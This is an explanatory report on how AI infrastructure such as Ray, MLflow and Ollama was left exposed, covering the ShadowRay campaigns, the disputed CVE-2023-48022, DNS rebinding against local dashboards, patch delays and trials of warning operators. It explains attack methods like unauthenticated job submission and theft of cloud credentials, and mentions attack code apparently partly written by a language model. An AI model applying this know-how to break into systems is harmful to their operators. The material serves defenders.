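Attackers hijacked Ray clusters in at least two campaigns between 2023 and 2025. Both times they got in by sending a job to a dashboard that had no login. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, knew about the missing login by August 2023 and considered it part of the design. Anyscale released a login in November 2025 but did not turn it on by default for any users until October 2026.

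### Five flaws and four fixes

Bishop Fox (2023), a security testing company, found three flaws in Ray on August 22, 2023, and reported them to Anyscale six days later. It published them on November 27, after the customary 90-day wait.

Two of the three flaws were ordinary coding mistakes. One let a visitor make the dashboard fetch any web address, including an internal one where a machine on Amazon's cloud gets its credentials. The other let a visitor read files on the server, such as the private key that Ray uses to log in to the rest of the cluster. The third flaw was that the dashboard had no login, so anyone who could connect to it could submit a job containing any command. This flaw was listed as CVE-2023-48022, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

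An intruder could get well beyond the cluster, because Ray's standard setup on Amazon's cloud gave the cluster's machines full permissions over the account's rented machines and storage. Bishop Fox's testers used one node's credentials to change the start-up settings of another machine, which gave them administrator control of it the next time it started.

Other people had found the same flaws. Harry Ha reported the web-address flaw in July 2022 to huntr, a platform for such reports run by the security company Protect AI, but the report stayed private until November 2023. Bryce Bearchell sent huntr two reports about the missing login around the time Bishop Fox contacted Anyscale. Huntr closed both because Anyscale said the behaviour was intended.

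Protect AI published its own findings on November 16, including a module for Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit, that submitted a malicious job to Ray. A working attack was therefore available for download before CVE-2023-48022 became public on November 28. Protect AI did not list the missing login as a vulnerability.

The finders' reports led to five CVEs. Anyscale announced on November 30 that it had fixed four of them. Two of the fixes came in version 2.8 and the other two in version 2.8.1, which the release list of Ray (2025) dates to December 1. Anyscale did not fix the fifth, the missing login.

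### Why Anyscale declined to fix the fifth

Anyscale gave its reasons in a blog post, *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023). It argued that Ray exists to run whatever code its users send, so running code is not a fault. By the same reasoning, the company called even the four flaws it had fixed "bugs", not vulnerabilities. One of them let a visitor run code by sending the dashboard a malformed web address. But anyone able to send that address could also have submitted a job, so the bug did not let an intruder do anything new.

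Protection therefore has to come from outside the cluster, where operators must block connections from untrusted machines. The missing login does little harm when they do this, and Anyscale treats a failure to do so as a mistake in the network, not in Ray. For that reason, Anyscale described the missing login as "not in our opinion a vulnerability, or even a bug".

Anyscale had considered adding a login anyway, but held back because it feared that users would trust the login too much and neglect the network, leaving them with a "facade of security". Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* reports that Anyscale also held back because a login was complicated to add and might break programs that already used Ray.

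In the same blog post, Anyscale nevertheless accepted that "reasonable minds can differ" and that a login could be useful as a second layer of protection. It therefore promised to add one in "a future release", but gave no date.

The argument is coherent, but it holds only if operators know they have to isolate the cluster and can do so. Bishop Fox notes that Anyscale updated its documentation after the disclosure to warn of the danger of exposing Ray, which suggests the company thought its earlier warnings could be clearer. The argument also requires trusting everyone inside the network equally. Ray had an optional mode in which machines proved their identity with certificates, but an operator who used it still couldn't let a colleague view the dashboard without also letting them run code.

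### What a "disputed" CVE is

Because Anyscale rejected the report, the CVE entry carries the label "disputed". The CVE Program, which manages the identifiers, doesn't decide who is right.

The entry pairs a nearly maximal severity score with Anyscale's position that the report is "irrelevant" because Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022*, the copy in Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities, still has the label. Its note now adds that customers can use an optional token login from version 2.52.0.

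Security teams normally handle a CVE by installing the first safe version. CVE-2023-48022 had no safe version, so teams had to change the network around Ray instead, and a list of installed software can't show whether they did.

### The first campaign

On March 26, 2024, Oligo Security reported that it had found hundreds of compromised Ray clusters and named the campaign ShadowRay. The victims included medical companies, video analytics firms and universities. Ray keeps a history of the jobs it has run, and on these clusters the history included the intruders' commands.

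The histories show that intruders repeatedly read the file in which Linux stores scrambled passwords. Oligo's researchers also found database passwords, private keys for remote login, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and the payment company Stripe. For most of these, they describe what an intruder could have done, such as replacing a company's models on Hugging Face, but don't report that anyone did it. They gave the OpenAI tokens to OpenAI and notified many of the companies.

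The evidence for cryptocurrency mining is much firmer, because the miners were still running. The command that starts a miner usually includes the account that gets paid. Oligo traced one of these accounts to a mining pool, a group that shares its earnings, where the account ranked 148th of 3,216.

The report values the machines and computing power that attackers might have taken at almost a billion dollars. That figure is based on cloud prices of up to $858,480 a year per machine, and reaching it would take nearly 1,200 machines at the top price. It is roughly a year's rent for the machines, which is very different from what the victims lost or the attackers earned.

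Oligo says the attacks had gone on for at least seven months, but its evidence for the early part is weak. The earliest miner it saw dates from February 21, 2024. The start date of September 5, 2023, comes from scan data showing that an address had the relevant port open by then, which does not show that anyone had broken in. The well-documented activity covers about five weeks. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, also gives September 2023 as the start, but it cites Oligo, so it is not independent evidence.

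Anyscale told TechTarget that, to its knowledge, no Anyscale customer had reported related malicious activity. Its customers use a hosted version of Ray that has a login, so the lack of reports is not evidence about the people at risk, who run the free software themselves. Two days after Oligo's report, Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted 315 exposed dashboards.

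### Oligo's answer to Anyscale

Oligo Security accepted that Ray is supposed to run code, but objected that many operators had no realistic chance of learning they were in danger.

Some operators had copied unsafe settings from an example. According to Oligo, many ready-made setups on GitHub make the dashboard listen on all interfaces and forward its port, and the official guide for running Ray on Kubernetes also encouraged people to expose it. Oligo overstates this by writing that the dashboard "always" listens this way, since Ray's default is loopback, but an operator who starts from a sample file gets its settings. In August 2026 Anyscale told users to check their cluster files, container images and Kubernetes templates for the setting that makes the dashboard listen on all interfaces.

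Oligo also spoke to an unstated number of industry experts, who did not know that the dashboard could accept jobs and had not heard of the CVE. Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, another company that sells cloud protection, similarly complained to VentureBeat that nothing protects some critical parts of such projects except "a note on the last page of the documentation".

Oligo also noted that many security scanners, the programs companies run to find known flaws in their own systems, skip disputed entries. Google's database did not list the flaw at all when Oligo checked. Oligo therefore called it a "shadow vulnerability".

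That description was fair in March 2024 but soon became outdated. Tenable's *Ray Dashboard Job RCE (CVE-2023-48022)* (2024) adds a check for the flaw to Nessus, one of the best-known scanners. The check dates from April 19, less than a month after Oligo's report, and tests a server over the network, so it can find an open dashboard. GitLab's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) belongs to a scanner that reads the list of packages a project uses. Such a scanner can warn a team that it has Ray, but it would give the same warning about a well-isolated cluster and one open to the internet.

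### The port checker

Anyscale responded to the attacks within a day. Its *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) introduced a free program that operators can use to check whether outsiders can reach their cluster.

The checker runs a small Ray task on every machine in the cluster to list the ports that Ray is using. Each machine sends its list to a server on the public internet, which tries to connect back to those ports. Operators can use Anyscale's server or run their own. The test has to come from outside because a service that listens on all interfaces may still be unreachable from the internet, for instance behind a security group. If the connection succeeds, the checker outputs instructions to confirm the result and shut the cluster down immediately.

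The server tests only whether something answers on the port. That might be a proxy with a login or a different program, so a warning doesn't prove that the cluster is open to strangers.

A clean result is less reliable. The checker tests only the port numbers that Ray knows about, at the address from which the list arrived. If an operator publishes a container's port 8265 as port 80 on the host machine, the server tries 8265, gets no answer and reports no open ports. Ray's developers warn of false negatives like this with containers, Kubernetes and custom firewall rules. Operators most often have to change the bind address when they use containers, so the checker is least reliable in one of the settings where they most need it.

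### The second campaign

Ray still had no built-in login when Lumelsky and Elbaz described a second campaign on November 18, 2025. They had noticed it early that month, but think it may have started in September 2024. A different group of attackers exploited the same missing login and succeeded on clusters running the newest version of Ray.

The attackers began by sending a small job to dashboards all over the internet. The job made any machine that ran it contact an address they were watching, which showed them which clusters were open. A second job measured each cluster's processors and graphics cards and took about 60% of them, leaving enough for the owner's work to continue. Ray's scheduler places jobs on any machine it is told to use, so the attackers didn't have to break into the cluster's other machines one by one. If a job failed, they read the error message on the dashboard and corrected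 the next attempt.

Comments in the attack code suggest that a language model wrote parts of it. The code gave the miners names that looked like those of normal system programs, and it shut down rival groups' miners. One hijacked cluster had more than a thousand machines, whose computing power would have cost over $3 million a year to rent. The intruders also reached databases and companies' files, including the 240 GB archive of code, models and data.

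Hijacked clusters then searched for other open Ray dashboards. Lumelsky and Elbaz call this self-propagating, like a worm (a program that spreads without human help). In their account, though, a newly found cluster signaled the attackers, who then supplied the full program. The spread was probably automated, but it seems to have depended on the attackers' own systems as well as the infected clusters.

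The infected machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a public page on GitLab, a code-sharing site. After Oligo reported the page, GitLab removed the account on November 5. By November 10 the attackers had a new page on GitHub. GitHub blocked that account on November 17, and the attackers replaced it within two hours.

Removing the pages may have interrupted updates to infected machines, but it left the dashboards open, so the attackers could submit new jobs to the same clusters with a new download address. Only the clusters' operators could lock the attackers out, and Lumelsky and Elbaz don't report how many did.

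### How the login arrived

Three days after that report, *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced the login that Anyscale had promised in 2023. Despite the timing, the work must have begun before the report, because the feature changed how nearly every part of Ray communicates. The announcement called the login a "missing layer" in Ray's security, though Anyscale had previously refused to call its absence a bug.

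Some accounts suggest that Ray had a login much earlier than it did. In March 2024, Anyscale wrote that it would include "these capabilities", meaning the port checker, in version 2.11. TechTarget described the checker as an authentication tool and told readers to expect authentication in that version. Ray's *Releases* page lists a command for checking open ports among the new features of 2.11.0, but no login.

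| Date | Version | State of the login |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2023 | 2.8.1 | None; promised the day before |
| April 17, 2024 | 2.11.0 | None; port checker built in |
| November 26, 2025 | 2.52.0 | Available but off |
| October 2, 2026 | 2.59.0 | On for clusters that a script starts on one machine |
| Not released by the end of November 2026 | 2.61 | On for every cluster unless the operator opts out |

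Saglam wrote in the announcement that the login would ship as "an opt-out", which normally means a feature is on unless the user turns it off. But Ray 2.52.0 shipped with the login off. Saglam probably meant "opt-in", since the next sentence says the login would become the default later. In May 2026, Ray's *Token Authentication* page still gave "disabled" as the default.

On the day Ray 2.52.0 came out, VulnCheck, which is authorised to issue CVE identifiers, issued CVE-2025-34351 for this setting. Six days later, VulnCheck withdrew it at the request of MITRE, the non-profit that administers much of the CVE Program. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, now lists it as rejected, giving as reasons that the setting was not a valid vulnerability under the vendor's own security model and that the new identifier conflicted with CVE-2023-48022.

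The second reason is routine, since two identifiers for the same problem cause confusion. The first goes further than the "disputed" label did. The CVE program took no side on CVE-2023-48022, but here it accepted the vendor's account of what the product was supposed to protect against. By that standard, a vendor can keep a missing login out of the CVE system by stating that operators are responsible for securing the network.

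NVD leaves rejected entries out of its normal search results. The older entry remains, but its description names only versions 2.6.3 and 2.8.0. An operator who installed 2.52.0 and compared version numbers could easily conclude that the problem no longer affected that version, although the login was off.

### How the arguments have held up

Nobody has refuted Anyscale's premise that Ray is a tool for running submitted code, and the login changes only who may submit it. The claim that isolation outside the cluster can work has also held up. The attacks reached clusters whose operators had not isolated them, and Red Hat's *Implementing best practices* describes a platform that applies Ray's security recommendations automatically.

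The assumption that operators would provide the isolation has proved the least accurate. Hundreds of clusters were open to the first campaign, four months after Anyscale publicly repeated its warning. Twenty months later, after two rounds of publicity and the release of a free checker, the attackers in the second campaign still found clusters with a thousand machines. An operator who pays for a cluster that size is unlikely to be a hobbyist, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation.

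Anyscale's fear that a login would give operators a false sense of security is harder to judge, because Ray had no login to study. The fear has some basis, since an eavesdropper can copy an unencrypted token and a shared token can't limit what each colleague may do. But the attackers in both campaigns submitted jobs to dashboards that required no credentials, and a long random token would have stopped them at that step. Some operators might have protected their networks less carefully if they had a token, but it is hard to see how that could have led to more break-ins than having neither a login nor a protected network.

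The concern about breaking existing programs was well founded. Ray had more than 237 million downloads by the time the Linux Foundation announced the project's new host in *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*. Ray's instructions for version 2.61 show how many setups the change affects. For example, some operators had followed the old advice and put a proxy with its own login in front of the dashboard. If they turn Ray's login off and the proxy passes on its login details with each request, Ray will reject the requests until they reconfigure the proxy.

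The new version removes some of these difficulties, because Ray's cluster launcher will automatically create a token and copy it to every machine. But the difficulties don't explain why users waited two years for a login that was off by default, since an optional feature wouldn't break anyone's programs. Anyscale didn't explain the delay in its posts. It may have had other priorities, or the feature may have been hard to build.

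Oligo was right about the sample files, though nobody has counted how many hijacked clusters came from them. Its claim about scanners explains less than it seems to, because Nessus had been able to check for the flaw for about nineteen months by the second campaign, and attackers still found many open clusters. Operators who never scan their machines would have missed the warning whether or not the CVE was disputed. The dispute probably did the most harm by leaving operators without a fixed version to install.

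### A web page that reaches the laptop

Both campaigns needed a dashboard that strangers could connect to, but exploiting CVE-2025-62593 did not require one. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains how a web page could submit a job to Ray on a visitor's laptop, even when Ray listened only on loopback.

Loopback accepts connections from any program on the same machine, including the web browser. When a developer opens a page, the browser runs the page's scripts, which can send further requests through it. Browsers restrict this with the same-origin policy, which broadly lets a script exchange data freely only with the site it came from.

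But the browser identifies a site by its name, and the name's owner decides which numerical address it points to. An attacker can let a page load normally and then point the site's name at 127.0.0.1, the visitor's own machine. Because the name hasn't changed, the browser lets the page's script communicate with any service listening there. This technique is called DNS rebinding, after the Domain Name System, which translates names into addresses.

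Browsers attach a label to each request that identifies the type of browser. To block requests from web pages, Ray refused those with a typical browser label. But Firefox and Safari let a script change the label, as the web standard permits. If a developer running Ray opened a malicious page, or a page with a malicious advertisement, in either browser, an attacker could run commands on the laptop without any click. The attack failed in Chrome, which doesn't let scripts change the label.

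This time Anyscale agreed it was a vulnerability. Ray had tried and failed to keep web pages out, so the fault was in the code. Version 2.52.0 replaced the label test with a proper check of where a request came from. The people who found the flaw had reported it privately, and the full explanation and a demonstration of the attack became public with the fix on November 26, 2025.

CISA added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog on August 17, 2026, almost nine months later, and gave federal civilian agencies three days to deal with it. Saglam confirms that the listing is accurate but doesn't describe the attacks. We therefore know that somebody used the flaw, but not how often or whether they were after AI research.

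The first fix was also incomplete. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2271* (2026), versions up to 2.53.0 blocked web pages from submitting or changing jobs, but not from deleting them. A malicious page could still destroy a training job or shut down a model that was serving users. Version 2.54.0 closed this gap, but pepy.tech counted 4.1 million downloads of 2.53.0 in the quarter up to October 2026, many of them presumably by automated systems that always fetch the same version.

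The flaw also weakens Anyscale's original argument. The company had told operators to draw a boundary around the cluster and let in only what they trusted. A developer's browser is inside that boundary, and it runs code from every site the developer visits. A firewall that blocks incoming connections doesn't help, because the request to Ray starts on the laptop and never leaves it.

Keeping a tool local is still good advice because it stops the mass attacks that hijacked the exposed clusters, but it isn't enough by itself. Saglam recommends turning on the token on development machines too, because a script from another site can't read or guess it and would fail even if Ray's browser check had another hole. The post also recommends listening only on loopback, and cites this flaw as a reason. Loopback keeps out other machines on an office network, but by Saglam's account the attack worked against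 a dashboard on loopback.

The researcher at the hospital first ran Ray on her laptop, where nobody else in the building could open the dashboard. With a version older than 2.52.0, browsing the web in Firefox while a training script ran would have put her at risk, though no internet scan would have counted her laptop as exposed. From version 2.59, the token that Ray creates for her script blocks attacks through the browser, but a head node she starts by hand may still lack a token.

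## Why advisories, patches and private warnings leave systems exposed

Operators could remove Ray's browser flaw by upgrading, but for two years no upgrade added a login. The usual system for reporting and repairing security problems works much better for coding flaws than for misconfigurations. Even coding flaws often remain unpatched on servers long after a fix exists, and attackers sometimes begin exploiting them within hours of an announcement.

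### From a report to an upgrade

Suppose a security researcher finds that the hospital's MLflow tracker has a coding flaw, CVE-2026-64849, and that its Ray dashboard accepts connections from any internet address without a login.

Like one of the flaws Anyscale fixed in Ray, the MLflow flaw lets an outsider make the server fetch internal web addresses, including the one that gives a cloud machine its credentials. According to SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft*, MLflow's default server accepted such requests without a login and returned the responses to the sender. An earlier version had added a protection that attackers could bypass.

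The researcher reports the flaw to MLflow's developers, who fix it in version 3.15.0. An authorised organisation issues a CVE, and a public notice, called an advisory, lists the affected versions. Security scanner companies add the CVE to their lists. The hospital's scanner finds an older version on the tracker's machine and alerts an administrator, who installs the new one without the researcher having to contact the hospital.

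If the researcher reports the dashboard to Ray's developers, they would rightly answer that the hospital's network settings are at fault. They have no code to correct, so they won't release a fixed version, and the researcher has to identify and write to whoever runs the machine.

Ollama's users have tried to solve the problem for all operators at once by asking for a login. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) lists the attempts. When users asked in October 2023 how to protect the program with a key, they were told to put a proxy in front of it. In September 2024 a contributor submitted working code for a password login, but Ollama's founder rejected it, again recommending a proxy "for the time being". Further requests and contributions in 2025 also failed. The founder explained that operators need many different kinds of login, which existing proxy programs already provide.

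LeakIX, which runs a search service for exposed systems, calls it negligent of the vendor to treat the missing login as a feature request. That is harsh, since the vendor has a reason for its decision. But while the decision stands, no CVE is issued and no scanner raises an alert.

Many scanners also work by comparing version numbers, so they can miss unsafe settings. In *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security*, Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt (2026) describe tests of 25 "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out GPUs. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates these providers. One provider gave them a monitoring dashboard that used a key with access to the logs and performance data of every customer, including banks, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. Another provider had added a new key to separate its customers' machines on the internal network but left the default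 key active, so the testers could see 532 machine names and connections, some belonging to other customers. Both problems could occur even with fully updated software.

A scanner can miss even a flaw with a CVE if it doesn't detect the affected program. Programs inside a container don't appear in the host machine's list of installed software, and a researcher can install MLflow in her own folder from a notebook without asking an administrator. According to Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), teams frequently deploy model servers outside the normal security review, and scanners often don't cover these tools until well after a flaw becomes public.

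Somebody then has to act on the alert, but the researcher responsible for the hospital's test machine may have left. Even an attentive owner may put off upgrading, because it requires restarting the program, which can interrupt a training job that has been running for a week.

### How quickly attackers follow an announcement

LMDeploy, a model-serving program developed at Shanghai AI Laboratory, had a flaw similar to MLflow's. When a user sent it the address of an image, it fetched the image without checking whether the address was internal. Shortly after the advisory came out, Sysdig set up a decoy running the faulty version. The first attack came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the advisory appeared on GitHub's main advisory page. Over eight minutes, a single attacker tried to get the machine's cloud credentials and find databases behind the server.

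The 12-hour figure depends on which notice is used as the starting point. LMDeploy's developers published the advisory on their project page on April 18, 2026, about three and a half days before the attack, and the CVE was in the US government's database 30 hours before the attack. Sysdig counts from an even later notice because people can't easily search the project pages. But the decoy didn't exist until after that notice, so it couldn't have recorded an earlier attack. It had only one visitor, so the case shows how fast an attack can come, but not how soon a typical LMDeploy server would be attacked.

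No ready-made attack program was public at the time, but the advisory named the file, the parameter and the missing check. Sysdig thinks this was enough for the attacker to work from. It also says AI models make it easier to turn such a description into an attack. That is plausible, but nothing in the recorded session shows that this attacker used an AI model.

Operators of MLflow had more notice if they saw the disclosure before the flaw received a CVE. Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) dates the disclosure to August 2, and OSV's database entry (2026) dates the CVE to August 17. WatchTowr, which sells monitoring of exposed systems, said in SecurityWeek that attacks began within hours of the CVE's assignment. CISA added the flaw to its KEV catalog on August 19, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's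 *MLflow security advisory (AV26-832)* (2026), and gave federal agencies two weeks to patch.

A team that followed MLflow's own announcements may therefore have had about two weeks' warning, while one that waited for a CVE alert had almost none. The timing suggests the CVE attracted the attackers, although earlier attacks may have gone unnoticed.

Few operators can match this pace. Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful of the GPU providers tracked security notices automatically. The others mostly patched once a month or less often. With a monthly cycle, a flaw announced on a random day stays unpatched for about two weeks on average.

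Installing MLflow 3.15.0 also repairs only the coding flaw, so a tracker that was open to everyone stays open after the upgrade.

### A fix without an announcement

In another case, a fix was available for more than two months before the flaw had a public CVE. On February 2, 2026, a researcher at the data security company Cyera told Ollama's developers about a flaw that let outsiders copy parts of a server's memory, which could include users' prompts and any passwords held in the program's settings. The timeline in Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) shows the developers replied with a proposed fix on February 25 and asked the researcher to obtain the CVE. According to the website Borecraft, the fix came out the same day in version 0.17.1, but the release notes didn't mark it as a security update.

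The researcher had warned the developers about this, because operators have no reason to hurry if they don't know that an update closes a security hole. The researcher asked MITRE for a CVE on March 2 and still had none on April 26. Echo, another organisation that can issue the identifiers, then assigned one within two days. The official record (MITRE, 2026) lists a publication date of May 4, 68 days after the fix.

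Until then, scanners that rely on CVEs could not flag the flaw. But Ollama's source code is public, so anyone who compared the new version with the old one could have found the fix and worked out what it corrected. The delay hid the flaw from ordinary operators much more effectively than from capable attackers.

Other reports to Ollama have gone worse. According to GCVE (2026), the vendor did not respond when first contacted about CVE-2026-7020, which affects versions up to 0.20.2. A working attack is public, although GCVE rates it as difficult to use. Operators are usually told to turn on automatic updates, but two further flaws affect Ollama's Windows updater. It does not properly verify that a new version is genuine, so an attacker could use it to install a program that runs at every login. Borecraft found no sign of a fix by version 0.23.2.

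### How many servers stay unpatched

In February 2026, LeakIX found 12,269 Ollama servers open to the internet without a login. Roughly 1,000 of them, or 8%, ran versions with CVE-2024-37032, the flaw that lets outsiders run code on the server. The other 92% had the fix. Some operators must have upgraded, while others first installed Ollama after the fix was released and got a patched version automatically.

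But all 12,269 servers were still open, so strangers could use even the patched ones. According to LeakIX, they could also copy the weights of private models. LeakIX points out that strangers will be able to reach any flaw later discovered in Ollama on all of these servers. A login would keep most strangers from reaching such flaws, though it wouldn't remove them.

Many operators appear to install Ollama and then not update it. The security company Malware Patrol scanned for Ollama servers and reports in *Thousands of Ollama Servers Publicly Accessible* that only about 7% of a sample of 4,400 ran the latest stable release, while 13% ran the much older version 0.5.7. An old version isn't necessarily dangerous, since many releases don't fix a security flaw, but these servers would probably also be slow to get an important security fix.

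Known flaws are much more common on servers running n8n, the workflow program. Pogorelec reports that 76.1% of the n8n servers whose version was visible to Censys ran a version with at least one flaw rated 9.0 or higher for severity. These servers store credentials for the other services they connect to. Some may have the affected feature turned off.

Censys has measured the pace of upgrades only for older business software. Exposed servers running Jenkins, which builds and tests programs, upgraded at a rate of 5% to 9% a month, and the rate changed little when a new flaw became public. If those rates held, half the servers would upgrade in about 7 to 14 months. For Cleo's file transfer software, the usual rate was 1.9% a month, so upgrading half would take three years.

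Cleo's customers upgraded much faster after CISA listed two flaws in Cleo's software as exploited and a ransomware gang claimed to have used them. By January 2025, 63% of the Cleo servers that Censys saw again had a newer version. The listing and the gang's claim came too close together to show which one prompted the upgrades. For all four products Censys followed, the share of servers on the oldest versions changed by about one percentage point or less in more than two years. Many of those servers are probably abandoned, so no announcement would reach anyone responsible for them.

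Professional providers also leave old flaws unpatched. In 2025 NVIDIA fixed a flaw in its software for using GPUs inside containers. The flaw let a malicious container run code with full rights on the machine running it. When Nanos and colleagues tried this on several providers in 2026, they escaped the container and took control of the virtual machine around it. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, which was a further barrier. At another provider, poor network settings and software more than two years old on a shared cluster let them run code in a second customer account, which the provider had set up for the test.

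Patching also doesn't undo earlier damage. In 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed let outsiders read the memory of web servers that used the encryption software OpenSSL, including the secret keys that prove a website's identity. Among the million most popular websites, 73% of those still vulnerable two days after the announcement had patched within a month, but only about 10% had replaced their certificates, the files that go with those keys. Of the sites that did, 14% reused the old key, which gave them no protection if somebody had already copied it. The hospital would make the same mistake if it upgraded its tracker but kept using the cloud credentials stored on it.

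*SIExBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can repair code flaws that leak sensitive information. The best system fixed 39.1% of 161 real cases, and 62.1% of the failed attempts produced a valid patch that still left the information exposed. The study excluded repairs that required configuration changes, so it did not test whether these systems could find and close the hospital's open firewall.

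### Trials of warning operators

Patches can't correct a misconfiguration, so whoever finds one can only warn the operator. Researchers have tested such warnings in controlled trials on ordinary internet systems, but not on AI servers.

In one trial, university researchers found 588,686 servers that were still vulnerable to Heartbleed more than two weeks after its announcement. They excluded devices such as printers and firewalls, whose owners often had no way to patch them, and looked up the complaints address for each remaining network. They divided the resulting 4,648 contacts at random into two groups, emailing the first on April 28, 2014, and the second on May 7. Each email listed the vulnerable servers and linked to instructions.

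After eight days, 39.5% of the contacts in the first group had patched at least one server, compared with 26.8% of those still waiting for a warning. The difference is substantial, but a contact with a thousand vulnerable servers counted as a success after patching one. Both groups reached about 57% within a couple of weeks of the second mailing. By then everyone had received a warning, so we can't tell from the trial whether warnings increased the final number of repairs or only sped them up.

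Over 77% of contacts never replied, but 59% of those had patched something after three weeks, so a lack of reply doesn't mean that nobody acted. In a small survey, all 17 respondents already knew about Heartbleed. When explaining why some servers were still vulnerable, they most often said that they didn't directly control those servers or that their own scans had missed them.

*Hey, You Have a Problem* (Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2016) tested warnings about less famous flaws. The researchers took 43,865 websites with known flaws in the publishing system WordPress and 925 with previously unknown flaws specific to each site, and divided them into five equal groups. They warned four groups, each through a different channel: general addresses such as "info@", the registered contact for the domain name, the hosting company, and trusted intermediaries such as national computer emergency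 response teams (CERTs). They sent up to three emails, two weeks apart. The fifth group received no warning during the trial.

Among the WordPress sites, writing to the domain's registered contact worked best, but it raised the repair rate by only 3.1 percentage points over the group without warnings, or 280 extra websites. About a quarter of all the WordPress sites had fixed their flaws by the end, and most of them would evidently have done so without a warning. Among the 925 sites with their own flaws, warnings sent through intermediaries worked best, and owners fixed 31 sites, or 16.8% of the group warned that way.

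Only 2,064 of the 35,832 warnings, or 5.8%, reached their intended recipients. When the owner of a vulnerable site read the warning, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Multiplying the two gives 2.3%, which is close to the small improvement the researchers measured. Hosting companies were easy to contact but often didn't forward the message, and the five largest, which hosted about a quarter of the sites, didn't react at all.

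In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016) included a problem more like an open Ray dashboard, industrial control systems exposed to the internet. They warned thousands of organisations about this and two other network problems, varying the recipient, length and language of the warnings. A detailed email sent directly to the network's registered contact worked best and had a measurable effect, but most contacts did nothing, and those who acted often fixed only some of their systems.

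The two studies from 2016 had different results for reminders and for how much detail to put in the email. Li and colleagues found that repeat messages did not lead to more repairs, whereas Stock and colleagues found that reminders got more people to open the report. Both can be true if most people who open the report after a reminder then repair nothing. Li and colleagues got their best results by putting all the details in the email, but Stock and colleagues got worse results that way than by sending a link. They suspect that their full message was too long.

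*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020) describes a more encouraging trial, this one involving a misconfiguration. The researchers studied 4,594 owners of 4,754 websites that used Google Analytics without the setting that obscures visitors' IP addresses. They conclude that senders who cannot impose fines can still persuade owners to correct such a setting, and they recommend presenting the problem as one of legal compliance where possible. In a survey with 477 responses, owners also described what made them trust the message. Many used the researchers' self-service tool, and some wanted help by email or telephone.

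### Whether AI operators would respond

The operator of an AI server may be harder to reach than the owner of a website. The best channel for warning the WordPress sites was the contact registered for the domain name, but most of the AI services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain name. Someone who finds one of these services usually has to write to the company that owns its block of IP addresses. Amazon, Hetzner, OVH and Contabo host about a third of the Ollama servers in LeakIX's count. The Heartbleed researchers left Amazon out of their trial because it doesn't directly manage its customers' machines, so their results don't cover one of the most common hosts of AI servers.

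In other ways the task should be easier. Someone who has set up a GPU server can probably change a firewall rule, which takes a few minutes and doesn't require a new software version, whereas many website owners in the earlier trials may have depended on somebody else for repairs. The server's operator may still hesitate if colleagues use the open port every day, because closing it means first setting up a tunnel or a proxy.

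The legal argument would suit the hospital well, because patients' letters on an open server are a data protection problem whatever the software. It would mean little to a student whose server holds only a free model. That student might respond better to a message about the electricity bill, but none of these trials tested one.

The GPU providers in the SemiAnalysis tests had stronger reasons to respond, because the testers were about to publish ratings of them. Nanos and colleagues report that every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or had one that the testers verified within 90 days. A written confirmation is weaker evidence than a test. One provider patched a serious leak within a week, while another needed repeated reminders over a few months. When providers were slow, unresponsive or confrontational, the testers told customers and investors about the problem. An independent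 researcher who finds one open notebook has no comparable influence.

Hosting companies can do more than forward warnings by email. Ordinary warnings had produced disappointing results, so *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied quarantine, in which a provider cuts off a vulnerable system until its owner repairs it. A cloud company could instead block only the open port, which would still get the attention of an owner who ignores email. But this would sometimes interrupt a service that was public on purpose, and mistakenly blocking a hospital's system could do real harm.

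### Why the number of open servers recovers

Even a very successful campaign has only a temporary effect if people keep exposing new servers at the same rate. A simple model with invented numbers shows how quickly the effect fades.

Suppose operators expose 1,000 new servers a month, and each stays open for six months on average. The total settles at 6,000, because about a sixth of the open servers then close each month, and the same number of new ones appear. A campaign now persuades the owners of 40% to close them at once, leaving 3,600. The next month begins with 1,000 servers opening but only about 600 closing, so the total rises by roughly 400 a month at first. As it grows, more servers close each month and the rise slows down. If t is the number of months since the campaign, the number of open servers is

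E(t) = 6000 − 2400 · exp(−t/6)

The 6,000 is the level the total returns to, and the 2,400 is the gap the campaign created. The last factor starts at one and shrinks towards zero as new servers fill the gap. Half the gap is gone after about four months. The table compares this with a change that halves the number of newly exposed servers from the same date but does nothing about existing ones.

| Months later | Open servers after one campaign | Open servers if only 500 new ones appear each month |
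|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,600 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 4,544 | 4,820 |
| 6 | 5,117 | 4,104 |
| 12 | 5,675 | 3,406 |
| 24 | 5,956 | 3,055 |

The campaign has a larger effect than the change in new exposures for the first three and a half months, and a smaller one from then on. It still reduces the total time that servers spend open in its first year by about a sixth, and some owners might otherwise have lost data in that time. Repeating it every six months with the same success would hold the average number of open servers at around 4,050.

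However, a 40% success rate is optimistic. Stock and colleagues' best channel for WordPress sites achieved a gain of 3.1 percentage points. At that rate, the campaign would close 186 servers, fewer than the number of new ones that appear in an average week.

The model also assumes that every open server is equally likely to close in a given month, but some test machines disappear within days, while abandoned ones stay for years. If warnings mostly reach attentive owners who would soon have closed their servers anyway, the effect fades faster than the formula predicts. The number of new exposures isn't constant either. Exposed AI software has been growing quickly, so a real campaign would take place while the total was rising.

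### Whether publishing flaws helps defenders or attackers

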